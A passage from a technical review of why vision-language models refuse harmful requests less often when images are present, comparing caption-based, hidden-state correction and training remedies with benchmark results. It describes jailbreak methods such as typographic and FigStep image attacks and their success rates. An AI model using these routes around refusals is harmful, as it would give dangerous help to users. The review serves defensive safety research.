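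A model that reasons before it answers did no better. Ding and colleagues added written reasoning to the text refusals and trained MiMo-VL-7B-RL on them. Its correct responses to dangerous MSSBench cases fell from 19.7% to 16.7%, and FigStep attacks succeeded 8.6% of the time, down from 11.0%.

Qwen2-VL's results depended heavily on the kind of danger. The same text-trained weights gave safe replies to 67.4% of VLSBench but handled only 3.8% of the dangerous MSSBench cases correctly. VLSBench often depicts recognisably dangerous things, such as drugs or weapons, whereas MSSBench uses everyday activities that are dangerous only in a particular place. Training on text refusals may teach a model to be wary of drugs wherever they appear, but it does little to help the model notice that a normally harmless activity is dangerous in the setting shown.

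Forgetting probably doesn't cause such failures, because a text-only backbone never had to use a picture of the surroundings to judge whether an activity is safe. To refuse, the model would have to connect the image with what the user wants to do.

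## What happens when image representations are moved toward text?

Text-only safety training changes how the backbone responds to harm without changing the image input. Representation alignment instead moves image representations toward text and leaves the backbone's response to harm as it was. If the unfamiliar-input account is right, this should be enough to restore refusals.

### Replacing the picture with a caption

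The crudest way to make an image resemble text is to replace it with text. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called ECSO. The model first answers the request as usual, then judges whether its answer is harmful. If it judges the answer harmful, it describes the image with the user's question in mind and answers again using the description instead of the image.

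The idea came from an observation on VLSafe, which pairs harmful typed requests with harmless pictures. Four of five models gave harmless replies only about 20% of the time when they were shown the pictures, but all five did so nearly every time when the pictures were removed. LLaVA-1.5-7B could still classify 1,000 of its own replies as safe or unsafe with over 95% accuracy, whether or not it had the picture, so the picture interfered with refusing much more than with judging a finished reply.

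On the MM-SafetyBench pictures with a harmful phrase printed underneath, ECSO raised LLaVA's rate of harmless replies from about 49% to 86.4%. (The paper gives the starting average as 32.1%, but its figures for the eight categories average 48.8%, which also matches the 37.6-point gain it reports.)

That result is better than turning images back into text can explain, because only 81.9% of replies were harmless when users typed the questions as plain text. Gou and colleagues attribute the difference to their final prompt, which tells the model to answer in a "HARMLESS and ETHICAL" way. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) provide indirect support in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, where they found that another defensive prompt moved the hidden states of both harmful and harmless requests toward those of harmful text. Part of ECSO's success therefore probably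 comes from telling the model to be careful.

Gou and colleagues also put the picture back alongside the caption to test whether removing it was necessary. On VLSafe, 85.6% of replies were harmless with the picture and 91.8% without it. ECSO had raised the rate by 71.3 points and restoring the picture lowered it by only 6.2, so over 90% of the improvement remained. The caption and the instruction must therefore account for most of the improvement on VLSafe, although Gou and colleagues conclude that the picture's absence is the key. Removing the picture mattered more on MM-SafetyBench, where the harm is in the picture.

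LLaVA's replies to pictures without writing needed much less correction. They were harmless 85.0% of the time even without ECSO, slightly more often than its replies to plain text. This high rate may have little to do with safety. In one example, the picture was meant to represent hacking into a bank account, but LLaVA apparently missed the harmful meaning and gave advice on setting up a workspace for a computer project.

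Captions also lose information. ECSO limits this loss by captioning only when the model judges its first answer harmful, which rarely happens with ordinary questions. When Zou and colleagues captioned every image, LLaVA's score on MM-Vet, the general test of visual ability, fell from 30.5 to 25.4, and an early Qwen model's fell from 40.9 to 30.3.

### Correcting the hidden states

Liu, Shang and colleagues keep the picture and correct its effect inside the model. Their method, Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation (CMRM), applies the formula in which an image displaces the hidden state from where it would otherwise be. In its more precise version, the program handles each request as follows:

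1. It runs the model on the text alone and records the hidden state at the last position of each layer, h_t.
2. It runs the model on the same text with a meaningless picture, such as a blank one, and records h_c.
3. It runs the model on the real input, whose hidden state is h_o, and replaces that state with

h\* = h_o + α (h_t − h_c).

The number α sets the strength of the correction. The published paper derives this formula with a plus sign, but its later equation for the intervention has a minus sign, as does the equation in the preprint. The minus sign appears to be a mistake, because it would push the state further from text, and the paper's plot of the hidden states shows them moving closer.

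An illustration with invented numbers makes the difference visible. Suppose that hidden states have only two coordinates and that the model refuses whenever the second is above 3.5. The text alone gives h_t = (1, 4), so the model refuses. A blank picture gives h_c = (4, 2) and the real picture gives h_o = (5, 3), so with either picture the model answers. The correction is h_t − h_c = (−3, 2). With α = 1,

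h\* = (5, 3) + (−3, 2) = (2, 5),

and the model refuses again. With the minus sign, the result would be (8, 1), further from text than before. With α = 2, it would be (−1, 7), which overshoots the text state and ends up almost as far from it as the uncorrected state was.

When α = 1, the formula can also be written as

h\* = h_t + (h_o − h_c).

The corrected state is the text-only state plus the difference between the state with the real picture and the state with a blank one. If the typed request is harmful by itself, the correction starts from a state that already leads to a refusal. For a request with a blank picture, h_o and h_c are the same, so the correction returns the text-only state and is almost guaranteed by design to succeed.

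A version that needs less computation uses one direction for all requests. The program computes h_t − h_c for a set of examples and takes the first principal component, the direction along which these differences vary most. Standard principal component analysis subtracts the average first, which would discard any displacement that all the examples share, so this version may measure something different from what the formula describes.

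### Results with real and blank pictures

Liu, Shang and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes and ShareGPT4V, a similar model also built on Vicuna. They used a version of Llama 3.1 to judge the replies. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies on VLSafe.

| Input or remedy | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 61.5 | 31.8 | 57.1 |
| Blank picture | 56.9 | 38.5 | 52.4 |
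| Text alone | 1.9 | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| Original picture, one correction for all requests | 5.4 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| Original picture, separate correction for each request | 3.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Original picture, VLGuard mixed into training | 2.0 | 1.1 | – |

For the smaller LLaVA, adding the original picture raised the unsafe rate by 59.6 points, and adding a blank one raised it by 55.0. The content of the pictures therefore made little difference, as we might expect when they are harmless and the questions don't depend on them. For the larger LLaVA, the blank picture raised the rate more than the original did. This is some of the best evidence that the mere presence of an image can disable refusals in LLaVA, though compliance bias would produce the same pattern.

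The separate corrections removed almost all of the smaller LLaVA's increase. They came within about a point of data mixing, without any training.

The second test set, JailbreakLLMs, has 330 prompts that people wrote to get around safety training, each paired with a related photograph. ShareGPT4V gave unsafe replies to 19.3% of the prompts with photographs, 10.2% as text alone, and 8.3% as text with a caption added. Separate corrections lowered the rate to 1.1%, a larger improvement than a return to text would explain.

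A direct push toward refusal could account for this. For a harmful request, the text-only state usually leads to a refusal and the blank-picture state often doesn't, so the difference between them includes whatever separates refusing from answering. Liu, Shang and colleagues' experiments have no control to isolate this effect.

The correction at least works on requests other than those used to estimate it. When estimated from VLSafe alone, the single direction lowered the smaller LLaVA's unsafe rate on JailbreakLLMs from 21.5% to 6.1%. It also improved the other two models.

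### Too much correction

A stronger correction is not always better. Liu, Shang and colleagues report several model replies to a request for ways to hurt people with skis. With the single direction at α = 1, LLaVA gave bland advice about skiing responsibly. At α = 2, it replied, "I am not sure about something". The separate correction produced a proper refusal at α = 0.7, but at α = 1 the reply was "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what you mean."

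All of these replies are harmless, but only one clearly refuses because the request is harmful. A low unsafe rate can therefore result from confused or off-topic replies as well as from restored refusals.

Performance on ordinary tasks fell only slightly at the settings used for the main results. The smaller LLaVA's accuracy on ScienceQA fell from 68.0% to 65.9% with the single direction and to 66.1% with separate corrections. Its score for conversations about images fell from 79.2 to 78.7 and 77.3, respectively. The larger model's scores hardly changed. But neither test focuses on harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the correction could have increased over-refusal without affecting these scores much.

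### Removing only the safety-related part

CMRM adds back the whole difference between text and a blank picture, including parts that may be unrelated to safety. Zou and colleagues tried to isolate the relevant part. They first trained linear classifiers to distinguish harmful from harmless requests using LLaVA's hidden states. The classifiers were about 90% accurate in the middle layers when captions replaced the pictures, but only about 65% accurate with the pictures themselves.

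The classifiers trained on text labelled about 70% of the harmful requests as safe when given picture inputs. The pictures had moved the hidden states toward those of harmless text. The cosine similarity between this shift and the direction from harmful to harmless text was above 0.7 for attacks that worked and below 0.2 for those that failed.

The 65% accuracy seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' conclusion that LLaVA can still recognise harm in requests with images. But a linear classifier might miss information that the model can use, and the test set had only 32 harmful requests, each in three visual forms. The harmful requests also came from MM-SafetyBench and the harmless ones from LLaVA's tuning data, so the classifiers may partly have learned to tell the two sources apart.

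Zou and colleagues' remedy is called ShiftDC. It first computes a safety direction s, the average hidden state for harmless text minus the average for harmful text. For each new request, the model writes a caption of the picture. If h_img is the hidden state with the picture and h_cap is the state with the caption in its place, the displacement is h_img − h_cap. ShiftDC removes only the part of it that lies along s:

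ĥ = h_img − [(h_img − h_cap) · s / ‖s‖²] s.

In the two-coordinate illustration, let s point straight down, so that a lower second coordinate means a safer-looking request. If the captioned version is at (2, 4) and the picture version is at (5, 3), the correction moves the picture version to (5, 4). The model then refuses, and the first coordinate, which might carry visual detail, stays the same. Adaptive drift correction does nearly the opposite. It leaves the refusal direction alone and removes the rest of the displacement.

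Taking the dot product of both sides with s gives

ĥ · s = h_cap · s.

The corrected state has exactly the same value along the safety direction as the captioned version. ShiftDC is therefore close to ECSO applied to a single direction, with the caption determining how dangerous the request looks and the picture supplying everything else. One of the paper's supporting results is also weaker than it appears. Zou and colleagues plotted the corrected states and found that harmful and harmless requests had become separable, but the formula makes that likely, because the captioned versions were already separable. The model's behavior after the correction is better evidence.

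The table gives attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-SafetyBench pictures with printed phrases. The first two rows are averages of Zou and colleagues' per-category figures. The "Caption" column gives results for their version of ECSO, which captions every image and skips the model's check of its first answer.

| Categories | Text alone | Picture | Caption | ShiftDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight clearly harmful categories | 22.5 | 53.3 | 18.8 | 10.3 |
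| Five on politics and professional advice | 92.0 | 98.0 | 96.7 | 97.0 |
| All thirteen | 49.2 | 70.5 | 48.8 | 43.6 |

The five categories in the second row include legal, financial and health advice. LLaVA answered most of those questions when they were asked as text, and ShiftDC had almost no effect on them. The unfamiliar-input account predicts this, because moving an image toward text can't make the model more cautious than it is with text. A general push to refuse should have reduced these answers too, unless it was too weak to overcome the model's tendency to give advice.

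The first row fits less well because ShiftDC's rate is less than half the text rate. Malware requests explain part of the difference. LLaVA answered 59.6% of them as text and 10.2% with ShiftDC. Without them, the averages are 17.2% for text and 10.3% with ShiftDC. The remaining gap might come from wording, because the text questions and the captioned requests are phrased differently.

Scoring adds more uncertainty. Zou and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list that includes "However", "harmful" and "avoid". A reply that answered a harmful question would therefore count as a refusal if it added a warning containing one of those phrases. The list was the same for every method, so it can't easily explain a fall from 53.3% to 10.3%, but the rates themselves may be too low.

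ShiftDC also reduced the success rate of FigStep attacks on LLaVA from 62.4% to 8.5%, compared with 9.7% for captions. Its advantage over captions was clearer on ordinary tasks, where LLaVA scored 30.4 on MM-Vet with ShiftDC, almost the same as its original 30.5. The correction therefore preserved the visual detail that captions lose.

The two methods work best on different ranges of layers. On LLaVA, CMRM worked best when it corrected all 32 layers, with 4.3% unsafe replies on VLSafe, compared with 16.9% when it corrected only layers 5 to 24. ShiftDC worked worst when it corrected all 32 layers and best when it started in the middle layers. Zou and colleagues suggest that the early layers do not yet represent safety as a clear direction. That would matter much more for ShiftDC, which depends on such a direction, than for CMRM. Neither result identifies the layers where images first interfere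 with refusals.

### Training images to resemble text

Captions and corrections require extra computation for every request. In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) instead train the model to produce text-like hidden states for images. They found that the usual training methods do not transfer the backbone's safety on text to toxic images.

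Ordinary training rewards the model for producing the right words about an image, which it can learn to do even if the image's hidden states are quite different from those of a description with the same meaning. Xu and colleagues' method, text-guided alignment (TGA), adds a term to the training loss that pulls the hidden states for an image toward those for its caption. TGA also retrieves text related to the image to guide this alignment. Gap-regularised pretraining has a similar aim but is applied while the connector is trained.

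Xu and colleagues report that TGA transferred refusals from text to toxic images without any safety training on images, while preserving performance on ordinary visual tasks. TGA's training data, unlike VLGuard's, contains no refusals of image requests, so the improvement can't come from practice in refusing them. But TGA changes the model through training, so it provides less direct evidence than CMRM about what an existing model had retained.

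### The missing comparison with the original backbone

CMRM and ShiftDC correct a model's hidden states without changing its weights. If LLaVA refuses after such a correction, its weights must already have been able to produce the refusal. This rules out the most extreme forgetting account, in which visual tuning destroys the ability to refuse.

The model may still have forgotten some of its safety training during visual tuning. Liu, Shang and colleagues describe their text-only results as the performance of the LLM backbone, but they tested LLaVA without an image, and its language weights had already been through visual tuning. Lowering the unsafe rate with images to LLaVA's own rate on text therefore doesn't show how much the text rate had risen during tuning.

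The smaller LLaVA gave unsafe replies to only 1.9% of VLSafe's requests when they were presented as text, so visual tuning can't have raised that rate by more than 1.9 points. Forgetting alone is therefore a very poor explanation for the 61.5% rate with pictures. But VLSafe's requests are plainly worded, and visual tuning weakens refusals of disguised requests more. After tuning, over half of the text attacks on Lee and colleagues' version of Llama 2 Chat succeeded. A correction that only made images behave like text would leave that model about as vulnerable to image versions of those attacks.

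VLSafe also puts the harmful content in the typed text, so CMRM's success there does not show how a model responds to harm in a picture. The tests of ECSO and ShiftDC come closer to showing this, because MM-SafetyBench and FigStep put the harmful phrase in the image, but both methods first use a caption to turn that phrase into ordinary text. Dangers that depend on the surroundings would be much harder for these methods to catch, because the caption would have to mention the relevant detail.

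## Does the correction revive the safety learned in text, or simply push the model to refuse?

CMRM and ShiftDC stop many attacks, but they may do this either by reviving the safety learned in text or by making the model more likely to refuse in general. Experiments from 2026 distinguish these explanations better and make it likely that some of the safety learned in text remains usable, but none fully rules out a general increase in refusal.

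### Refusal without recognition of harm

A model can refuse a request without representing it as harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined hidden states in three text-only chat models at two points in the prompt. At the end of the user's request, the states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the prompt, after the formatting markers that follow the request, they grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse.

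The researchers then took harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and added a question about whether the request could cause harm. The models normally said no. Pushing them along the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests tended to change the answer to yes. Pushing them along the refusal direction usually left the answer at no, even though this tends to make a model refuse when no question is added. *HARC* (2026) likewise found that the two directions diverge in some layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

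This matters for the image experiments because they measure the hidden state at the end of the prompt. If multimodal models resemble the text models, that state shows more reliably whether the model is about to refuse than whether it has detected harm. Zhao and colleagues also found that training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal signal of harm, so a model could stop refusing such requests while still detecting that they are harmful.

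### Subtracting drift without adding refusal

In *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, Guo and colleagues tried to remove the push from the correction. They took the average displacement between text and other media and discarded the part along the refusal direction r, which left the drift direction g. At every layer, they replaced the hidden state h with

h′ = h − λg,

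where λ sets the strength. Because g is at right angles to r, this leaves the state exactly as far along the refusal direction as it was. Attacks nevertheless generally became less successful as λ increased. This happened in all three models tested, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen3-Omni-30B, which accept text, images and sound.

The correction can increase refusal of harmful requests without directly changing the refusal coordinate, because later layers compute refusal from the corrected state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a later layer adds refusal equal to the evidence of harm minus the drift, or nothing if the result is negative. A harmful image with 4 units of harm and 3 of drift receives 1 unit of refusal. If the correction removes 2 units of drift, the image receives 3 units. A harmless image with no evidence of harm receives none, with or without the correction.

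Guo and colleagues looked for this pattern by making a small correction in earlier layers and measuring

S = (h̃ · r − h₀ · r) / ‖r‖,

where h₀ is the original state at a later layer and h̃ is the state there after the correction. In Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, S grew through the middle and late layers for harmful inputs, and grew most for those the model had originally answered. It changed little for harmless inputs. A uniform push toward refusal would have moved both kinds, so this is the best evidence in the paper that the model still had a selective response to harm.

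The right angle between the drift and refusal directions is weaker evidence that the correction does more than push the model to refuse. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that intervening on one direction in a text model can change how strongly the model expresses another at right angles to it. Intervening on the drift direction could therefore indirectly make the model refuse more in general. The case against that depends on the difference between harmful and harmless inputs, not on the angle.

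Guo and colleagues' estimate of the drift may also be flawed, because all 472 requests they compared in matching text and non-text forms were harmful. If images weaken the model's recognition of harm, the average displacement includes that weakening, and subtracting it adds a signal of harm to every input. Removing the part along r would not reliably prevent this, because r came from comparing refused and answered harmful requests and may not capture what separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The weak response of harmless inputs is evidence against this, but a small added signal of harm might not be enough to make an ordinary question look dangerous. Estimating the drift from harmless pairs would be a better test.

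Guo and colleagues argue that drift makes the refusal direction less useful. They grouped harmful inputs by amount of drift and measured how well r separated those the model refused from those it answered. In all three models, more drift was correlated with poorer separation and more successful attacks, but inputs with more drift also differ in format. However, the correction partly restored the separation in Qwen3-Omni, which makes a causal role for drift more plausible.

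### Comparison with a plain push to refuse

Guo and colleagues also tested whether the correction simply pushes the model to refuse, by adding r to the hidden states, a method called refusal steering. On Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, refusal steering lowered the average attack success rate from 65.7% to 3.3%, while their full method, adaptive drift correction (ReGap in the paper), lowered it to 20.8%. But refusal steering also cut accuracy on OmniBench, which asks questions about images and sounds together, from 32.4% to 15.0%, and on MMAU, a test of audio understanding, from 66.0% to 15.0%. Adaptive drift correction raised both scores slightly, to 34.8% and 66.8%.

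The correction clearly does less damage than refusal steering, but part of its advantage comes from deciding when to act. For each input, the program makes a trial correction with λ = 0.1 and measures S. If S is above a threshold, it applies a larger correction, and otherwise a smaller one. This rule distinguished harmful from harmless inputs with 92 to 100% accuracy, depending on the model and medium. Refusal steering acted on every input. The most important missing control is refusal steering applied only to flagged inputs, which might also have preserved ordinary performance.

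Guo and colleagues' three ability tests contain ordinary questions about images, sounds and academic subjects, so they could also miss a rise in over-refusal. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues added a blank image, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused far more of the harmless requests that sounded sensitive, but it still refused 2% of neutral requests, the same as before.

### Both families of remedy on images, audio and video

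Guo and colleagues compared adaptive drift correction with ShiftDC and with training on VLGuard or SPA-VL. Their main test, Omni-SafetyBench, presents the same harmful requests in different media. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, as percentages.

| Remedy | Images | Audio | Audio with text | Combined media | Video | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1 | 56.6 | 48.8 | 43.0 | 65.6 | 65.7 |
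| Adaptive drift correction | 17.1 | 8.9 | 25.8 | 25.8 | 34.0 | 20.8 |
| ShiftDC | 53.0 | 1.0 | 27.2 | 0.2 | 44.4 | 33.1 |
| VLGuard tuning | 34.1 | 37.4 | 21.0 | 19.2 | 72.8 | 36.1 |
| SPA-VL preference training | 63.2 | 45.8 | 35.2 | 34.2 | 88.6 | 56.2 |

Adaptive drift correction has the lowest average, but the averages are correct only if images are counted three times. If each column had equal weight, its lead over ShiftDC would be much smaller, at 22.3% to 25.2%. ShiftDC's near-zero rates on audio and combined media are not a strong reason to prefer it, because the model's accuracy on MMAU fell from 66.0% to 3.2% with ShiftDC. Guo and colleagues attribute such drops to unstable or meaningless output.

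The video column is the most surprising. Both kinds of safety training used still images, and both made video attacks more successful. At face value, this suggests that refusals learned from still images do not carry over to video, much as refusals learned in text often failed to carry over to images.

The scoring makes that conclusion unreliable, especially for SPA-VL. Guo and colleagues describe training the model to prefer informative safe answers to plain refusals. On Omni-SafetyBench, they then counted every reply that showed understanding and did not refuse as a successful attack. Some of the 88.6% may therefore be the safe, informative answers the model was trained to give.

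The VLGuard result is hard to interpret because the rate covers only the requests the model understood. VLGuard tuning raised OmniBench accuracy from 32.4% to 45.6%, so the tuned model may have understood more of the videos. If it answered most of the newly understood requests, the rate could have risen without the model becoming more willing to answer the others. The training was also light, with one pass over 1,000 examples from each dataset, about a third of VLGuard and less than 1% of SPA-VL. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that correction works better than safety data in general.

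The correction lowered attack success on audio and video without learning from any refusals in those media, but it did need calibration on audio and video data. Guo and colleagues used one part of Omni-SafetyBench to estimate the drift and set the threshold, then tested on another part, so the test had new requests in the same formats.

Results were mixed on MM-SafetyBench, which was not used for calibration. The attack success rate fell from 76.8% to 14.2% on Qwen2.5-Omni and from 58.1% to 36.3% on Qwen3-Omni. On MiniCPM-o it fell only from 69.8% to 65.4%, although the same correction had lowered that model's rate on Omni-SafetyBench images from 86.4% to 30.6%. This is possibly because MiniCPM-o's smaller coefficient for images with text is zero, so any request that the threshold failed to flag would have received no correction. A threshold set on one benchmark may flag fewer attacks in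 another.

MiniCPM-o's results for audio with text are harder to explain. The paper lists a coefficient of zero for flagged inputs, which would leave them unchanged, and −0.10 for the others, which would add drift. The threshold flagged 99% of harmful inputs, so almost all of them should have gone through unchanged, yet the attack success rate fell from 35.2% to 16.6%. Either the listed coefficients are wrong or something other than removing drift caused the improvement. Until we know which, this result cannot support the drift explanation.

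### One refusal direction, two thresholds

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested whether a direction learned from text could still produce refusals when an image was present. To get this "safety direction", d, they took the average hidden state at one layer for harmful text that the model refused, subtracted the average for harmless text, and scaled the result to length 1. Unlike Guo and colleagues' r, d may mix recognition of harm with refusal, because the two groups of text differ in both.

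To find how far a state must move along d before the model refuses, they searched for the smallest push that caused a refusal on each of 20 harmless inputs. They used the median push as the threshold, which they call the refusal boundary, and estimated it separately for text and for images.

Next, they moved 50 harmless image inputs by the image threshold along d, opposite to d, and perpendicular to d. They also calculated the share of harmful inputs that were already inside the boundary. All figures in the table are percentages.

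| Model | Refused after push along d | Refused after opposite push | Refused after right-angle push | Harmful text inside boundary | Harmful images inside boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78 | 6 | 4 | 31.9 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral 7B) | 68 | 8 | 18 | 31.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 92 | 0 | 0 | 91.6 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 82 | 0 | 0 | 89.0 | 51.9 |

The high refusal rates in the first column partly follow from how the push was sized. It was the median size needed to make the model refuse harmless image inputs, so the model should refuse about half of them by definition. The informative results are that such a threshold exists at all and that a push of the same size in another direction does little. A direction found in text can still trigger refusals when an image is present, so visual tuning has not destroyed that part of the refusal mechanism.

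In each of ten newer models, Li and colleagues identified between 48 and 130 neurons that helped produce refusals of harmful text. Setting these neurons to their average activity on harmless requests lowered refusals of harmful text by 9 to 33 percentage points. It was also the only intervention that consistently reduced refusals across different kinds of images. Models therefore seem to refuse requests with images through much of the same pathway they use for text.

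Zhang, Li and colleagues go further and describe the safety mechanism as intact, but their experiment shows only that the model can still refuse. All the inputs they pushed were harmless, so the resulting refusals were mistakes and don't show that the model recognises harm in an image.

They also did not test the original backbones, which were missing from the tests of CMRM too. "Intact" can therefore mean only that the mechanism still works in the finished model, and training may have damaged it.

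Separate thresholds also make the cause harder to identify. Suppose that harmful text scores 10 along d and the model refuses text above 8. If harmful images score 6 and the threshold is still 8, the images have moved along d, as the unfamiliar-input account predicts. But if they still score 10 and the threshold for images is 12, the model needs a stronger signal to refuse a request with an image, which would look more like compliance bias. Harmful images score below the threshold in both cases, so the fall from 91.6% to 42.6% in Qwen2.5-VL does not show which happened.

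### Training harmful images to cross the threshold

Zhang, Li and colleagues built a remedy, MMAligner, on the same measurements. For each image input x, they calculate

δ(x) = (h(x) − m) · d − τ,

where m is the average hidden state for harmless image inputs and τ is the image threshold. The model should refuse when δ is positive. For harmful images, training minimises the average of

0.5 · ln(1 + e^(−δ)) + 0.05 · max(0, δ)².

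The first term is large when the input is far outside the boundary, and the second grows when the input moves too far inside. For a single input, the two balance just inside the boundary, at a δ of about 1.2. These steps alternate with others that penalise any change in the hidden states of harmless image inputs. Without the limit on overshooting, refusal rates stayed at or near 100%, but scores on ordinary visual tasks fell.

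Training used small add-on matrices and only 200 paired examples from MM-SafetyBench. On the other 772 harmful requests, the average refusal rate across the four models rose from 38.1% to 99.8%, compared with 67.3% after ordinary refusal training on the same 200 examples. The calibrated models scored about 1 point lower on MMBench, a general visual test, and refused at most 3.3% of a small set of harmless image requests.

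The training labels each image as harmful or harmless, and a model that had lost the distinction could relearn it from those labels, so nearly perfect refusal does not confirm that the safety was there all along. The small number of examples makes relearning less likely, as does the improvement on SaLAD, a set of everyday dangers that the models had not seen in training. Refusals on SaLAD rose from 23.8% to 75.0% on average. However, every model's score on it is a multiple of 5%, which suggests a sample of about 20 requests.

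The judge's instructions also defined refusal broadly, to include any reply that only described the image, gave generic information, or offered a caution instead of complying. In one published example, before training, LLaVA-NeXT explained how to install hidden cameras. After training, it described the security camera in the picture and guessed that the image came from an instructional guide. That reply is safer, but it does not look like the return of a refusal learned in text.

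A baseline in the same paper may be more informative about the cause. Zhang, Li and colleagues froze the image encoder and the backbone, and trained only the connector on refusals of harmful images. The average refusal rate reached 70.8%. The backbone's weights did not change, so it must already have been able to produce those refusals given suitable inputs. This fits the unfamiliar-input account well but does not establish it, because the connector could have learned to recognise harmful pictures itself and turn them into whatever input triggers a refusal. The method also lowered the MMBench score by about 10%.

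MMAligner's repair weakened when Zhang, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the repaired models on 1,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA's instruction data. The average refusal rate fell to 83.0%. Among models given ordinary refusal training, it fell from 67.3% to 44.3%. Harmless visual training can evidently weaken refusals of image requests once a model has them, whatever the reason it originally lacked them.

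### Harm that the model recognises but does not refuse

The pushes and corrections described so far don't directly show whether the model recognises harm when it fails to refuse. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* for requests whose typed text was openly harmful. They sorted inputs to LLaVA-1.5-7B and two other models into harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and harmful requests that it answered.

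Wei and colleagues conclude that LLaVA detects the harm in requests it fails to refuse. In one of its later layers, the direction in which activations varied most separated harmless from harmful requests, whether or not the model refused them. The direction with the next most variation separated refused from answered requests. In the middle and deep layers, simple classifiers could distinguish harmless, refused harmful and answered harmful requests almost perfectly. Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings about danger or illegality.

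Zou and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion with ShiftDC, after finding that pictures led LLaVA to represent harmful requests internally as safe. The results may differ because their attacks conveyed the harm through the picture, while those of Wei and colleagues left it in the typed text. LLaVA could well recognise a harmful sentence but miss the same idea in an image. *V-DEAL* (2026) suggests that models can also fail to act on harm they recognise in visual content. It tested six models with harmful videos and innocuous questions, and concluded that weak understanding of the video could not fully explain the failures, because recognised risk did not produce a strong enough refusal signal.

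The classifiers can separate the groups, but that does not prove that the model uses the distinction. As in Zou and colleagues' tests, the classifiers may also have picked up on other differences between the harmless and harmful requests. The warnings are better evidence because they affect what the user reads, but a model might recognise the danger only once it has begun to write the answer.

The defence that Wei and colleagues propose, JRS-Rem, measures how far the image has moved a request from the refused group toward the answered group. Let d now be the unit vector from the average refused state to the average answered state, and h_t the state for the typed text alone. The relevant movement is

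s = (h − h_t) · d.

If s makes up more than a fifth of the total displacement, the program replaces h with h − s d. It follows that

(h − s d) · d = h_t · d.

The correction moves the request back to its text-only position along this direction, but no further. For openly harmful text, that is close to reviving text safety. On the HADES test, with pictures that combined a generated scene and printed words, the correction lowered LLaVA's attack success rate from 84.9% to 12.4%. Scores on ScienceQA and MME did not change, which suggests that the correction rarely acted on ordinary questions.

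Wei and colleagues' versions of CMRM and ShiftDC lowered the HADES rate only to 74.5% and 72.9%. CMRM also reduced LLaVA's MME score from 1,755 to 680. Liu, Shang and colleagues had reported a far better result for CMRM on a different test, with only slight losses on ordinary tasks. How well these corrections work evidently depends a good deal on the requests and on how the corrections are implemented.

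JRS-Rem also worked when only the picture was harmful, but this success is harder to attribute to safety learned in text. The typed part of such a request might just ask how to perform "this activity", so returning the hidden state to its position for those words alone should give the model nothing harmful to refuse. Yet LLaVA's attack success rate on the MM-SafetyBench version of these requests fell from 67.2% to 19.1%. The model may have combined the corrected state with information it retained from the picture, or the correction may have pushed it toward refusal regardless of the content. Applying the same correction to harmless pictures with the same typed words would help distinguish these explanations.

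## Do the two causes act together?

Forgetting and unfamiliar inputs could each weaken safety independently, but they could also interact in at least three ways. Forgetting could limit how much safety a correction to image inputs can restore. Training could itself leave image representations far from text representations. Visual tuning could teach a model to comply with harmful requests only when an input looks like an image, in which case the change in weights would affect safety only on unfamiliar inputs.

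### A ceiling on what alignment can restore

If the finished model often answers harmful requests in text, perfect representation alignment would make it answer the image versions just as often. Forgetting therefore limits the safety that alignment can restore.

In Lee and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2 Chat, visual tuning raised the attack success rate on text from 10.4% to 54.4%, and the rate on images was 96.2%. If the text and image tests are comparable, aligning images perfectly with text would lower the image rate by 41.8 points, to 54.4%. That would still be 44.0 points above the backbone's rate on text, and better alignment could not lower it further.

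The ceiling depends on which requests are tested. The tuned model's text rate was more than twice as high on WildJailbreak as on SorryBench, so the same alignment method could look fairly good on one test and poor on the other.

If this argument is right, repairing text safety should make alignment more valuable. Freezing layers 6 to 14 lowered the text rate from 58.6% to 41.3%, but lowered the image rate only from 97.3% to 91.5%, a fall of 5.8 points. Perfect alignment without freezing would have lowered the image rate to the text rate of 58.6%, a fall of 38.7 points. Both together would have lowered it to 41.3%, a fall of 56.0 points, which is 11.5 more than the sum of the separate gains. A text repair that has little effect on images by itself could therefore help much more once images can trigger the repaired refusals. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction.

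A correction can beat the ceiling if it also strengthens refusal. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, strengthen refusal deliberately. Their method subtracts the average hidden state for randomly coloured images, μ, to remove what all images have in common. It then measures how far the remainder points along a refusal direction d that comes from text, and computes

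s = max(0, (h − μ) · d) d.

Adding a multiple of s to h pushes the model further toward refusal, but only if the input already leans that way. The method limits the size of the push to keep the hidden state within the region that text examples cover. But a push within that region can still turn an answer into a refusal, perhaps even for a request the model would have answered as text, so the method's success does not show that text safety was undamaged.

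### The gap that connector training leaves

*Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* investigates whether training itself creates the unfamiliarity. Its measure of the modality gap, called MIR, treats the image vectors and the text vectors at each layer as two clouds of points. After rescaling the vectors and discarding outliers, it computes the Fréchet distance between the clouds,

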